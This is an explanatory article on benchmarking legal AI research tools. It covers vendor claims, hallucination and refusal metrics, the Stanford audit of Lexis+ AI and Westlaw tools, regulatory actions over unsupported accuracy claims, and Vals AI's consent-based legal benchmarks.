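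Thomson Reuters also ran a blind comparison in which 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 queries and chose between two answers to each. On legal queries, they preferred Thomson's answer in 54% to 64% of comparisons and the rival's in 26% to 33%. Thomson's system could search legal databases, while its rivals searched the web. The editors found Thomson's answers more complete and useful but about equal in legal soundness, with scores from 1.2 points below its rivals' to 2.4 above on a 100-point scale. They were also about as likely to prefer Thomson's system without its tools and detailed instructions (40%) as with them (41%). This suggests that their preferences reflected the style and coverage of the answers more than the quality of the research.

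Thomson Reuters deserves credit for publishing most of these details, including tests that Thomson lost, and for releasing a small version of the model for outsiders to examine. But Gillin (2026), in *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work*, noted that the launch results had not yet had extensive independent validation, and customers will mostly see the headline numbers.

### Thresholds, refusals and graders

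A threshold is the point at which a result counts as a success. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1* includes a near-pass rate, which counts tasks on which the model missed no more than one or two criteria. A tool that meets each of 62 independent criteria 95% of the time would succeed on 4% of tasks with no misses allowed, 18% with one and 40% with two. Version 1.1 also gives zero to any task with a hallucination that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. This rule makes sense for legal work, where inventing a case is worse than missing a minor point.

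Vendors can also raise an accuracy figure by leaving out the questions that a tool declined to answer. Suppose a tool gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and refuses 30. It is 60% accurate over all the questions and 86% accurate over those it answered. Both figures are useful, since a refusal takes up a lawyer's time but a wrong answer can lose a case. SimpleQA, a test of factual recall that Thomson Reuters ran on Thomson, combines the two figures using the harmonic mean, a kind of average, which here is 71%. A vendor that publishes only the 86% hides how often customers will get no answer, and a tool could score 100% on that measure by answering only the easiest question.

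Most of these benchmarks use language models as graders because experts can't mark thousands of long answers. Model graders are consistent and cheap, and vendors can check a sample of their marks against human ones. But these graders have their own biases, and sometimes a model grades its own answers. For example, GLM-5.2 was both the grader and a contestant on the set of lawyers' queries where Thomson led. Vendors can also pick the best of several private runs or model variants, so it matters how many they tried.

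### Benchmark scores and real work

Even a fair benchmark may be a poor guide to how well a tool will do a buyer's work. Thomson Reuters argues in its technical report that public legal tests are useful for comparing models but too standardised to resemble professional work. It says the usual tests don't include drafting a document under the constraints a practising lawyer would face. LAB comes closer, but its designers planted the problems that an agent has to find, whereas nobody can be sure how many problems a real client's files contain.

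Thomson Reuters has tried to make its own tests more like real work. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, describes CoCoBench, in which experienced lawyers write the assignments and review the results. One assignment is to assess an antitrust complaint against a client and write the client a memo. On 50 tasks, the reviewers preferred CoCounsel Legal's work to the expert's reference answer nearly 40% of the time. Alexander doesn't say how many of the rest were ties. CoCounsel Legal took under eight minutes per task, compared with six hours for a lawyer, but the six hours are an estimate and the eight minutes leave out the time a lawyer would need to check the work.

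As Alexander points out, such reviews can catch an invented case because anyone who looks it up will find that it doesn't exist. It is harder to notice that a real case, correctly cited, does not support the sentence attached to it.

### When regulators asked for the evidence

In the United States, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for factual claims about a product before they make them. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this rule, treats an unsupported claim as deceptive, so it doesn't have to prove that the product fails. Regulators have applied this rule to AI tools in only a few cases.

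Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance. According to the FTC, the developers had trained the underlying model to classify academic writing, but Workado sold it for all sorts of text. An order the FTC finalised in August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' accuracy without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence.

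DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. Because the FTC's complaint was that the claim was untested, it did not need an accuracy figure of its own. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and not to claim without evidence that it could replace a professional. The FTC finalised the order in early 2025.

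Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, makes software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. At least four major hospitals in Texas were using the product, according to the state's attorney general, who found that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure, or to have an independent auditor check it. The company paid no fine and denied wrongdoing.

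All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the evidence. The five-year Texas agreement ends in September 2029. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against the AI writing service Rytr, saying the order burdened innovation. That case concerned fake reviews, and the decision left the Workado and DoNotPay orders in force.

### How many checks an error rate needs

Pieces' claimed error rate of one in 100,000 would have been hard to prove even if it was true. By the rule of three, if testers check *n* cases and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. This rule generalises the calculation for CoCounsel's 90 tests. When the true rate *p* is small, the chance of finding no errors, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, is almost equal to e<sup>−*np*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

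For the upper limit to be one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 checks without finding a severe error. If they found one, they would need about 474,000. At five minutes per summary, 300,000 checks would take one clinician 25,000 hours, or about 14 years. A company could use software to check most of the summaries, but it would have to show that the software rarely misses a severe error. If the checkers caught only half of the errors, testers would need 600,000 checks without finding a severe error.

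A vendor's error rate also depends on whether it counts claims or answers. Harvey's *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations* describes a method in which models split each answer into factual claims and check each one against the source documents. Counting claims gives many more checks than counting answers, but a lower error rate. If one claim in 500 is false, an answer with 50 claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false claim. Errors also tend to cluster within answers, so 300,000 claims from 6,000 summaries are weaker evidence than 300,000 claims from separate summaries.

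A vendor could support a more modest claim with much less work. If one clinician checked 3,000 randomly chosen summaries, which would take about 250 hours, and found no severe errors, the vendor could advertise a severe-error rate below about one in 1,000.

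## An audit of legal research tools by Stanford researchers

Six academics, five from Stanford and one from Yale, audited legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and their colleagues put 202 legal questions to three of the companies' products and graded every answer by hand. They released their paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, in May 2024, and the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published it in April 2025 after peer review. The vendors had no say in the questions or the grading. The researchers declared no conflicts of interest, though one of them, Christopher Manning, advises several companies that work with language models.

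### The questions and the tools

The researchers divided their questions into four groups.

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Is it attempted arson if an owner tries to burn down their own warehouse, wrongly believing that this is arson? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
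| False premise | 22 | Find a case holding that a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight meant for solar panels can be charged with theft. |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named 1994 case? |

The researchers copied 40 of the general questions from a bar exam course and an existing legal benchmark, and wrote or adapted the other 162. Many questions in the second group are about recent changes in the law or points on which the federal appeals courts disagree. Each of these courts covers a region called a circuit, so the right answer can depend on where the client is. Ten of the false-premise questions take a real ruling and ask for a case that held the opposite.

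Two of the tools, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, search cases and statutes. The third, Ask Practical Law AI, belongs to Thomson Reuters, like Westlaw, but searches only the company's library of practice guides and checklists. All three use retrieval-augmented generation. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4, then a leading general model from OpenAI, without access to a document library. They told it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". This made its answers easier to compare with those of the legal tools, but it may also have led GPT-4 to guess when it would otherwise have declined to answer. If so, the comparison may make the legal tools look somewhat better than they were.

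The researchers ran the questions on Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and on AI-Assisted Research from 23 to 27 May. They started a new conversation for each question. After registering the questions, they changed the wording of 15, mostly to make clear that a question was about a federal court. Excluding those 15 lowers the hallucination rates by one or two percentage points for the legal tools and by four for GPT-4.

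### How the graders judged an answer

Graders first decided whether an answer was correct. They marked it incorrect if it contained any false statement, even one that had little to do with the question. They marked it as a refusal if the tool declined to answer or wrote about something irrelevant. All other answers counted as correct, including those that covered only part of the question.

The graders then checked the citations in correct answers. An answer was grounded if valid, applicable sources supported its important legal statements. It was ungrounded if one of those statements had no source, and misgrounded if the tool cited a source that did not support the statement or did not apply. Each answer's two grades determined which of three final categories it fell into, as in these replies to the question of whether the American Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

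| Reply | Correctness | Citations | Final category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
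| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it follows the documents that the system retrieved. The Stanford team also required those documents to be valid law that applied to the question. A faithful summary of a ruling from the wrong state would therefore meet only the usual definition.

This definition covers errors that a promise of "hallucination-free" citations does not. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 ruling from a federal court in Virginia, with a working citation. The answer implied that a Judge Ellis wrote the ruling, but Judge Brinkema did. The ruling was not notable either, since it was unpublished and only one other case outside its own history had ever cited it. The search had probably matched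 the judge's first name with the plaintiff, William Luther, in a short order that repeats the word "judge" nine times. The link led to a genuine document, as LexisNexis promised, but the whole answer was wrong. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both of the audit's questions about Wilgarten, while Westlaw and GPT-4 handled both correctly.

Even the narrower promise may not always have held. The researchers report that in early 2024 a user posted a screenshot of Lexis+ AI citing cases decided in 2025.

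Three people shared the first round of grading. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, then graded 48 of the answers again without seeing the first grades, and chose the same final category for 41 of them, or 85.4%. Two graders would sometimes agree by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>), where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which the graders agreed and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 if graders agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Here it was 0.77, which implies a chance agreement of about 37%. A kappa of 0.77 is good for legal judgements of this kind, but the graders still disagreed on about one answer in seven, so a difference of a few points between two products would mean little.

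### Results

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 131 (65%) | 85 (42%) | 40 (20%) | 98 (49%) |
| Incomplete | 37 (18%) | 51 (25%) | 128 (63%) | 17 (8%) |
| Hallucinated | 34 (17%) | 66 (33%) | 34 (17%) | 87 (43%) |
| Hallucinated, as a share of direct answers | 34 of 165 (21%) | 66 of 151 (44%) | 34 of 74 (46%) | 87 of 185 (47%) |

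All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, and Lexis+ AI was the most accurate. Westlaw's tool was less accurate than GPT-4, mainly because a quarter of its answers were incomplete. *AI on Trial* (2024), Stanford HAI's news story about the audit, reported Westlaw's hallucination rate as "more than 34%", but the counts in the published paper give 32.7%.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both have a hallucination rate of 17%. Ask Practical Law AI's rate is low because it left most questions unanswered or without a source, which gave it fewer chances to hallucinate. The researchers therefore also charted how often each tool hallucinated when it gave a direct answer. Their chart doesn't show exact figures, so the last row of the table is calculated from counts in the paper's appendix. When giving direct answers, Ask Practical Law AI was more than twice as likely to hallucinate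 as Lexis+ AI, and both Thomson Reuters tools did about as badly as GPT-4. This measure excludes all incomplete answers, including correct ones that lacked a source. Counting those correct answers as direct answers would make the rates somewhat lower.

A lawyer reading an answer already knows that the tool has not refused, so the last row is the better guide to how far to trust that answer. The 17% is closer to how often someone who uses the tool for every question will get a wrong answer.

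The audit had only 202 questions, so chance also matters. For 34 hallucinations in 202 answers, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 23%. For Westlaw's 66, the interval is about 27% to 39%, so luck in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap between the two. These intervals apply only to questions like the ones the researchers wrote, not to the different questions lawyers ask every day.

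### How the answers went wrong

The tools made mistakes about courts' holdings, meaning what the courts had decided. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, part of the money counts as returned. The Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. The researchers list three more Westlaw answers that reversed a holding.

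Court rulings also recount what each side argued or did, and the tools sometimes reported these accounts as the court's own decision. In a dispute over the online world Second Life, the court described the operating company's announcement that it would recognise users' intellectual property in what they created. Westlaw's tool reported that the court itself had recognised those rights.

The tools also sometimes relied on overruled cases. Lexis+ AI used a California case, *Arturo D.*, to explain when police may search a car for a driver's identity documents, but it cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled *Arturo D.*, as its source. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. The researchers suspected that it added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's own citation checker had flagged as bad law. If so,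 this safeguard against bad citations removed evidence that a statement was wrong.

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could often guess whether a hallucination came from poor retrieval or from misreading the documents. A hallucination can have several causes, but poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61% respectively. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", which is unrelated. Westlaw's tool more often retrieved useful documents but misread them. Thomson Reuters had stressed that its answers came from trusted Westlaw content, but a model can still misread trusted content.

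### The wrong product, and restricted access

The version that the researchers released on 23 May 2024 left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused them access to it. They tested only Ask Practical Law AI from that company. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that this compared one company's general research tool with the other's narrower product. The draft also quoted Thomson Reuters' "nearly zero" claim as if the results refuted it, though the claim was about the Westlaw tool. In a statement that Price (2024) reproduced the next day in *New Findings*, the company objected that researching primary law was not Ask Practical Law AI's "intended use".

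These were fair criticisms. Ask Practical Law AI can't search most of the cases and statutes the questions were about, which largely explains its refusals. In the researchers' defence, Thomson Reuters advertised Practical Law as a way to "deliver accurate answers quickly and confidently" across all major practice areas, and they had disclosed that it was the more limited product. But Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, complained in 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* that this explanation came only on page nine. He argued that Thomson Reuters had not singled out Stanford, because it had given the tool to no academic institution, and suspected that the team had published early to pressure the company.

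Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, and they ran all 202 questions in five days and released a new version of their study on 30 May. The tool gave accurate answers twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated twice as often. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool "did not fare well".

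Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and the paper's senior author, told LawNext that the refusals illustrated the paper's main point about secrecy. Lambert's account of them doesn't really refute this, because a company that keeps a product from all universities prevents independent research just as effectively as one that shuts out a single team, whatever its motives. Thomson Reuters also changed its mind only after bad publicity about another of its products.

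Researchers still face obstacles after they get access to a tool. LexisNexis's terms of service forbid customers to query its tools automatically, which is one reason the audit had only 202 questions. Tools from newer legal AI companies such as Harvey were even harder to get access to. Anyone who tests a closed product must also send the questions to its vendor, who could fix those particular answers without fixing the underlying fault. The researchers published half of their questions, with the tools' answers and their own grades, and withheld a random half to keep the whole test out of models' training data.

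Ho told Lerner, a journalist at Law360 Pulse, that academics should not have to check vendors' claims, and that law firms should use their buying power to demand public tests. Lambert worried that the Stanford study had made lawyers less willing to trust academics to do this checking, though he supported independent testing and suggested other universities that might do it. LexisNexis owns Law360, as the article disclosed.

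### Hard questions and strict grades

Thomson Reuters replied to the revised audit mainly by citing its internal figure of about 90% accuracy and objecting that the audit's questions were not typical. According to Legal Current, the company's own testing used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third, more senior lawyer settled any disagreement.

Westlaw's tool does not do much better without the odd questions, though the objection implies that it should. The false-premise and factual recall questions are the least like ordinary research, because few lawyers ask questions like the one about stolen sunlight, and an ordinary search will show who wrote an opinion. Without those 52 questions, Westlaw's hallucination rate rises from 33% to 37%, and its accuracy rises only from 42% to 45%. Lexis+ AI's figures hardly change. Westlaw's tool had refused to answer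 most of the factual recall questions or had answered them without a source, and it had handled the false premises fairly well. GPT-4 had also handled them well, with accurate answers to 20 of the 22 false-premise questions.

Westlaw's tool also hallucinated on questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors that courts weigh in deciding whether copying is fair use. In one set of 20 such questions, it hallucinated on nine, Lexis+ AI on none and GPT-4 on one. Twenty questions are too few to give a precise rate, but it is hard to attribute Westlaw's errors to trick questions. Customers may still ask easier questions on average, and the researchers agreed that their rate was not an estimate of how often lawyers see hallucinations in practice. They were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the vendors' marketing suggested, and hard but realistic questions suit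 that purpose.

The grading probably accounts for more of the difference. In Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), the company said that its tests look at "the overall helpfulness of answers" and the harm that errors might do. It added that inaccuracies often appear beside the right answer. 3 Geeks and a Law Blog noted that under the Stanford rules, an answer that made five points and got one wrong failed altogether.

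Dahn later explained why he thought this was too harsh. He distinguished correct answers with a wrong reference, otherwise correct answers with one wrong statement, and answers that are wrong throughout. He considered the first two fairly harmless because a lawyer would notice the problem by reading the cited cases or seeing that one paragraph contradicts the rest. The third kind was rare in his company's tests. The paper sorts the audit's 66 Westlaw hallucinations by cause, not by how badly they would mislead, so it doesn't show how many were of each kind.

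Dahn is right that a pass-or-fail grade treats a stray footnote and a reversed Supreme Court ruling alike. But his argument depends on lawyers reading every source, which he accepted they would have to do even if only 1% of answers contained errors. Even then, some errors would be hard to find. Westlaw's tool, for example, stated an overruled rule without citing a case that a lawyer could check.

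Both vendors also objected to the researchers' use of the word "hallucination". Thomson Reuters, which had traditionally used the term only for fabrication, told Artificial Lawyer that it rarely saw fabrication in the Westlaw tool. Jeff Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told LawNext that the researchers had taken a "wider position" on what the word covers. Fabrication is a real danger, and the legal tools do seem to have reduced it. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), more than 400 court cases worldwide have involved authorities invented by AI, but most of the reported incidents came from consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms.

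But the wider meaning is the useful one for a lawyer who has to rely on an answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not by itself make a legal claim reliable, and courts seem to agree. In April 2026 a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer whose briefs, prepared with Thomson Reuters' newer CoCounsel, contained false quotations. The court said that citing real authorities "does not absolve him", according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

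The dispute over the word has caused mistakes in the other direction too. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports that the audit found "fabricated citations" in 17% to 33% of answers. Those percentages cover every kind of false statement, as well as sources that don't support the claims they're cited for, and most of the audit's examples involve real cases. Someone who relied on the misquotation would wrongly expect a third of Westlaw's answers to cite cases that don't exist.

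Long answers are another possible reason for Westlaw's high rate. Leaving out refusals, its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and the researchers noted that a longer answer has more statements that can be false. As a rough estimate, if errors occurred at a constant rate per word and Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, about 31% of its direct answers would have contained a hallucination (1 − (1 − 0.206)<sup>350/219</sup>), instead of 21%. Westlaw's share was 44%, so length would account for a little under half of the gap between them. Length can't explain the 46% share for Ask Practical Law AI, which wrote the shortest answers.

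### New versions and old results

LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers had finished testing the first. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Pfeifer said that the new version addressed "many of the issues noted", and that the company's own analysis suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. He gave no figure for either version. The researchers had seen answers change even during their tests, particularly those from Lexis+ AI, and they made no claims about the second generation.

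The products have changed much more since then. LLRX advises reading the audit with caution in 2026, because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have both launched new assistants. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI, observes that independent tests appear slowly while the field changes rapidly. Buyers should not use the audit's percentages to choose a product today, but the percentages remain good evidence about the claims vendors were making in early 2024, since those claims were about the versions the researchers tested or similar ones.

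New versions also make it easy for a vendor to dismiss a bad result, and vendors can be selective about which results they dismiss. On 1 June 2024, about a week after Pfeifer had disputed the hallucination rate, LexisNexis published a post titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024). In the rest of the title, the company put the rate of accurate answers at "More Than Three Times" that of Ask Practical Law AI, the Thomson Reuters product that critics had called the wrong comparison. The researchers had added Westlaw's tool to the paper two days earlier, and Lexis+ AI's accuracy rate was about one and a half times that tool's (65% to 42%).

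The post acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect and that Thomson Reuters had not made its Westlaw tool available to law schools. It described the audit as independent and its results as "empirical data" that Lexis+ AI was superior in several key areas. It also repeated the promise that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

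## Later tests of legal tools and the vendors who stayed out

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had not agreed to the Stanford audit, and both criticized it afterwards. The two reports on legal tools that Vals AI published in 2025 include only products whose vendors agreed to take part and did not withdraw. The first report includes scores for a Thomson Reuters product but the second doesn't, and neither includes scores for a LexisNexis product.

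### Seven tasks for legal assistants

For the February 2025 report, eight law firms supplied more than 500 sample questions with ideal answers. The questions covered seven tasks, including redlining (marking up changes to a contract) and research in EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings. Cognia Law, a legal services company, found independent lawyers of average ability to answer the same questions. The lawyers had two weeks, worked without generative AI and did not know they were part of a study. A language model then checked every answer against a list of points from the ideal answer. For most tasks, Vals AI reported the pass rate on these checks.

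| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | Vincent AI (vLex) | Harvey Assistant | Oliver (Vecflow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | 71.1% | 73.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 94.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarising | 50.3% | 77.2% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 62.4% |
| Redlining | 79.7% | Not entered | 53.6% | 65.0% | Not entered |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | Not entered | 64.8% | 77.8% | Not entered |
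| Writing chronologies | 80.2% | 78.0% | Withdrew | 80.2% | 66.9% |
| EDGAR research | 70.1% | Not entered | Not entered | Withdrew | 55.2% |

On four of the tasks, at least one tool beat the lawyers, and Harvey equalled them on chronologies. The lawyers were well ahead on redlining and EDGAR research. On data extraction, the tools' lead could easily be chance. Vals AI gives a margin of 3.2 percentage points either side of the lawyers' 71.1%, which matches one standard error (the typical size of chance variation) for the 204 points checked. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide, from 65% to 77%, and would include the scores of three of the four tools. Even that is probably too narrow, because the 204 points came from only 30 questions.

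Vendors chose which tasks to enter, and this affected their averages. CoCounsel had the highest average in the study, 79.5% over four tasks. Harvey averaged 77.5% over six, including redlining, where both tools that entered did much worse than the lawyers. On CoCounsel's four tasks, Harvey would have come first with 80.6%. Vals AI pointed out that the overall averages aren't comparable, but vendors have little reason to repeat this warning when they advertise their own averages.

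### Two hundred research questions

Vals AI had meant to cover legal research in the February report but tested it separately and published the results in October as *VLAIR* (2025), short for Vals Legal AI Report. The study compared ChatGPT with products from three smaller legal AI companies, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms again supplied the questions, this time 200. An American firm provided lawyers to answer the same questions using any research tool except generative AI.

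This time, at least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it, and a third checked any mark of zero. The graders gave up to three points for accuracy, three for citations and two for presentation, weighted at 50%, 40% and 10% of the final score. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers they were compared with scored 69%.

The legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that lawyers scored 71%. The legal products did better than ChatGPT on citations, scoring 76% to its 70%, which Vals AI attributed to their access to legal databases. This suggests that a firm paying for a specialised research product is mainly getting better sources, rather than more accurate answers.

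The accuracy score is the share of possible points a tool earned, so a score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were right. Graders gave three points to a correct answer, two to a correct answer with minor errors, one to a correct answer too flawed to rely on, and none to a wrong one. A tool could score 80% by earning three points on 40% of the questions and two on the rest, or by giving perfect answers to 80% of the questions and wrong answers to the other 20%. A lawyer would much rather have the first tool, which gave no wrong answers. The Stanford graders failed any answer that contained a false statement, so the two studies' accuracy figures can't be compared.

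Alexi said in a press release that the study had "independently validated" its product and established it as a leading platform. Alexi's accuracy score was the same as ChatGPT's, and Counsel Stack scored highest on every criterion.

### How absent vendors change the average

The October report has no results for Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis or vLex, the three largest vendors of AI legal research. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had not opted in and did not tell LawNext why. vLex had agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one big vendor had taken part and then kept its results private. That vendor may be vLex.

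LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks in the earlier study after Vals AI had written the report, and stayed in only for legal research. When Vals AI moved legal research to a separate study, LexisNexis withdrew from that too.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* predicted that vendors would object to the three-month gap between the testing and the report. Artificial Lawyer thought this a fair argument but noted that the gap also affected the vendors who stayed in. It suggested that the big companies had more to lose, because even a one-point defeat would give their rivals a headline.

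Withdrawals can raise a published average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six products take a test on which lawyers score 74%. If the two weakest products then withdraw, the published average covers only the other four.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six published | 84% | 80% | 76% | 72% | 60% | 54% | 71% |
| E and F withdraw | 84% | 80% | 76% | 72% | – | – | 78% |

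The average product was three points worse than the lawyers and is now four points better, although no product has changed. Product D has dropped from fourth of six to last of four, which gives its vendor a reason to leave as well. If that vendor leaves, the average rises to 80%.

Asking vendors for consent can have the same effect at an earlier stage. If the vendors of E and F had expected to do badly and never entered, the published average would again be 78%, but readers would see no withdrawals to warn them. In February Vals AI listed the withdrawals, which covered five of 25 entries (one entry is one vendor on one task): three from LexisNexis, one from Harvey and one from vLex. Harvey's withdrawal left Oliver as the only AI tool on EDGAR research, so it was the top AI tool by default. The October report does not name the vendors that left.

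Outsiders don't know how the missing entries scored. Some may have done well, and LexisNexis said it left because of a product upgrade. But a vendor with a high score has an obvious reason to accept slightly outdated results.

Both reports disclose that Vals AI "has a customer relationship with one or more of the participants", without saying which. Neither names a funder in its acknowledgements. According to the investment research site Sacra's *Vals AI*, the company earns its money from businesses and AI developers. If product C in the example belonged to a customer, and generous grading of doubtful answers raised its score from 76% to 82%, the average of the four products would rise by only 1.5 points, but C would overtake B.

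There is no sign that this happened, and blind grading would have made it difficult in October. The relationship may matter more for the terms of the test, since a company that wants vendors as customers has a reason to let them withdraw.

Consent also has advantages. Vendors gave Vals AI direct access to most of the products, so it could submit questions automatically, which the Stanford team could not do. Vals AI checked with each vendor that the connection worked, so vendors have less room to complain later that it tested the wrong product. No vendor saw the questions beforehand. The results are therefore good evidence about the products in the reports, but not about legal AI products in general.

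### Did AI beat the lawyers?

The AI tools outscored the lawyers on legal research in October, but the lawyers had to work without generative AI. A firm is more likely to be choosing between lawyers with AI and lawyers without it, and neither report tested lawyers using the tools. Artificial Lawyer added that the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to keep digging and no partner telling them to look again. They took about 23 minutes per question on average.

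The questions also suited AI tools. Each was a single prompt that specified which law to search, such as federal case law or California statutes, and gave no chance to ask what the client wanted. Vals AI acknowledged that these hints meant it had not fully tested how well the products find sources. Legal tools sometimes choose the wrong jurisdiction, and a lawyer probably needs the hint less. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not fall.

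Lawyers also lost marks for brevity. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, and the ideal answer was that it generally doesn't, with several exceptions. The lawyers gave the basic definition and one court ruling but didn't explain the exceptions. They scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%. The case the lawyers cited was also not authoritative, which explains some of the gap. But Vals AI thought that lawyers' shorter answers often left out elements of the ideal answer that a longer one would happen to include. Lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products, so they seem to have been incomplete more often and completely wrong less often.

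Context mattered more than length on another question, about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised the vocabulary of securities deals and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because some took the question to be about real estate and others missed the right provisions.

The question-by-question figures in the October report either overstate AI's lead over the lawyers or measure something else. Vals AI reports that AI beat the lawyers on 150 of the 200 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of nine points where they were ahead. These figures imply an overall AI lead of at least 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the overall scores show a lead of five to nine. Perhaps the 31-point figure compares the lawyers with the best product on each question.

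Some features of the test worked against the AI products. Technical problems kept Counsel Stack and Midpage from answering seven questions between them, and Vals AI did not use the products' special workflows, such as those for searching all fifty states. In July 2025 these products could probably answer a well-defined research question about as well as a competent lawyer working alone, and much faster. Models have improved since, so a repeat of the test would probably favour AI more strongly.

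### Tests of models and products in 2026

Vals AI also tests language models on legal research. Its *Legal Research Bench* (2026) gives each model tools to search case law and the web, and a grader model marks the answers against rubrics written by lawyers. Thomson Reuters describes 208 held-out questions with an average of about nine rubric items each. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with an all-pass score of 55.3%, although it earned 90.6% of the available points with partial credit. Anyone can buy access to most models, so a developer would find it hard to keep a bad result out of the benchmark. But law firms usually buy products with their own search systems and databases, which these scores don't cover.

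The Stanford group returned to the commercial products in March 2026 with *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, which tested the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the law of all fifty states. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. They took their answer key from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile each year. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%.

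Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the government survey, but only half of its yes answers were right. Lexis+ AI found 29% of the laws, and 69% of its yes answers were right. A lawyer can check a law that a tool wrongly lists, but would have to redo the search to find one that it left out. When the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, Lexis+ AI changed its answers to 12 of 24 questions, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

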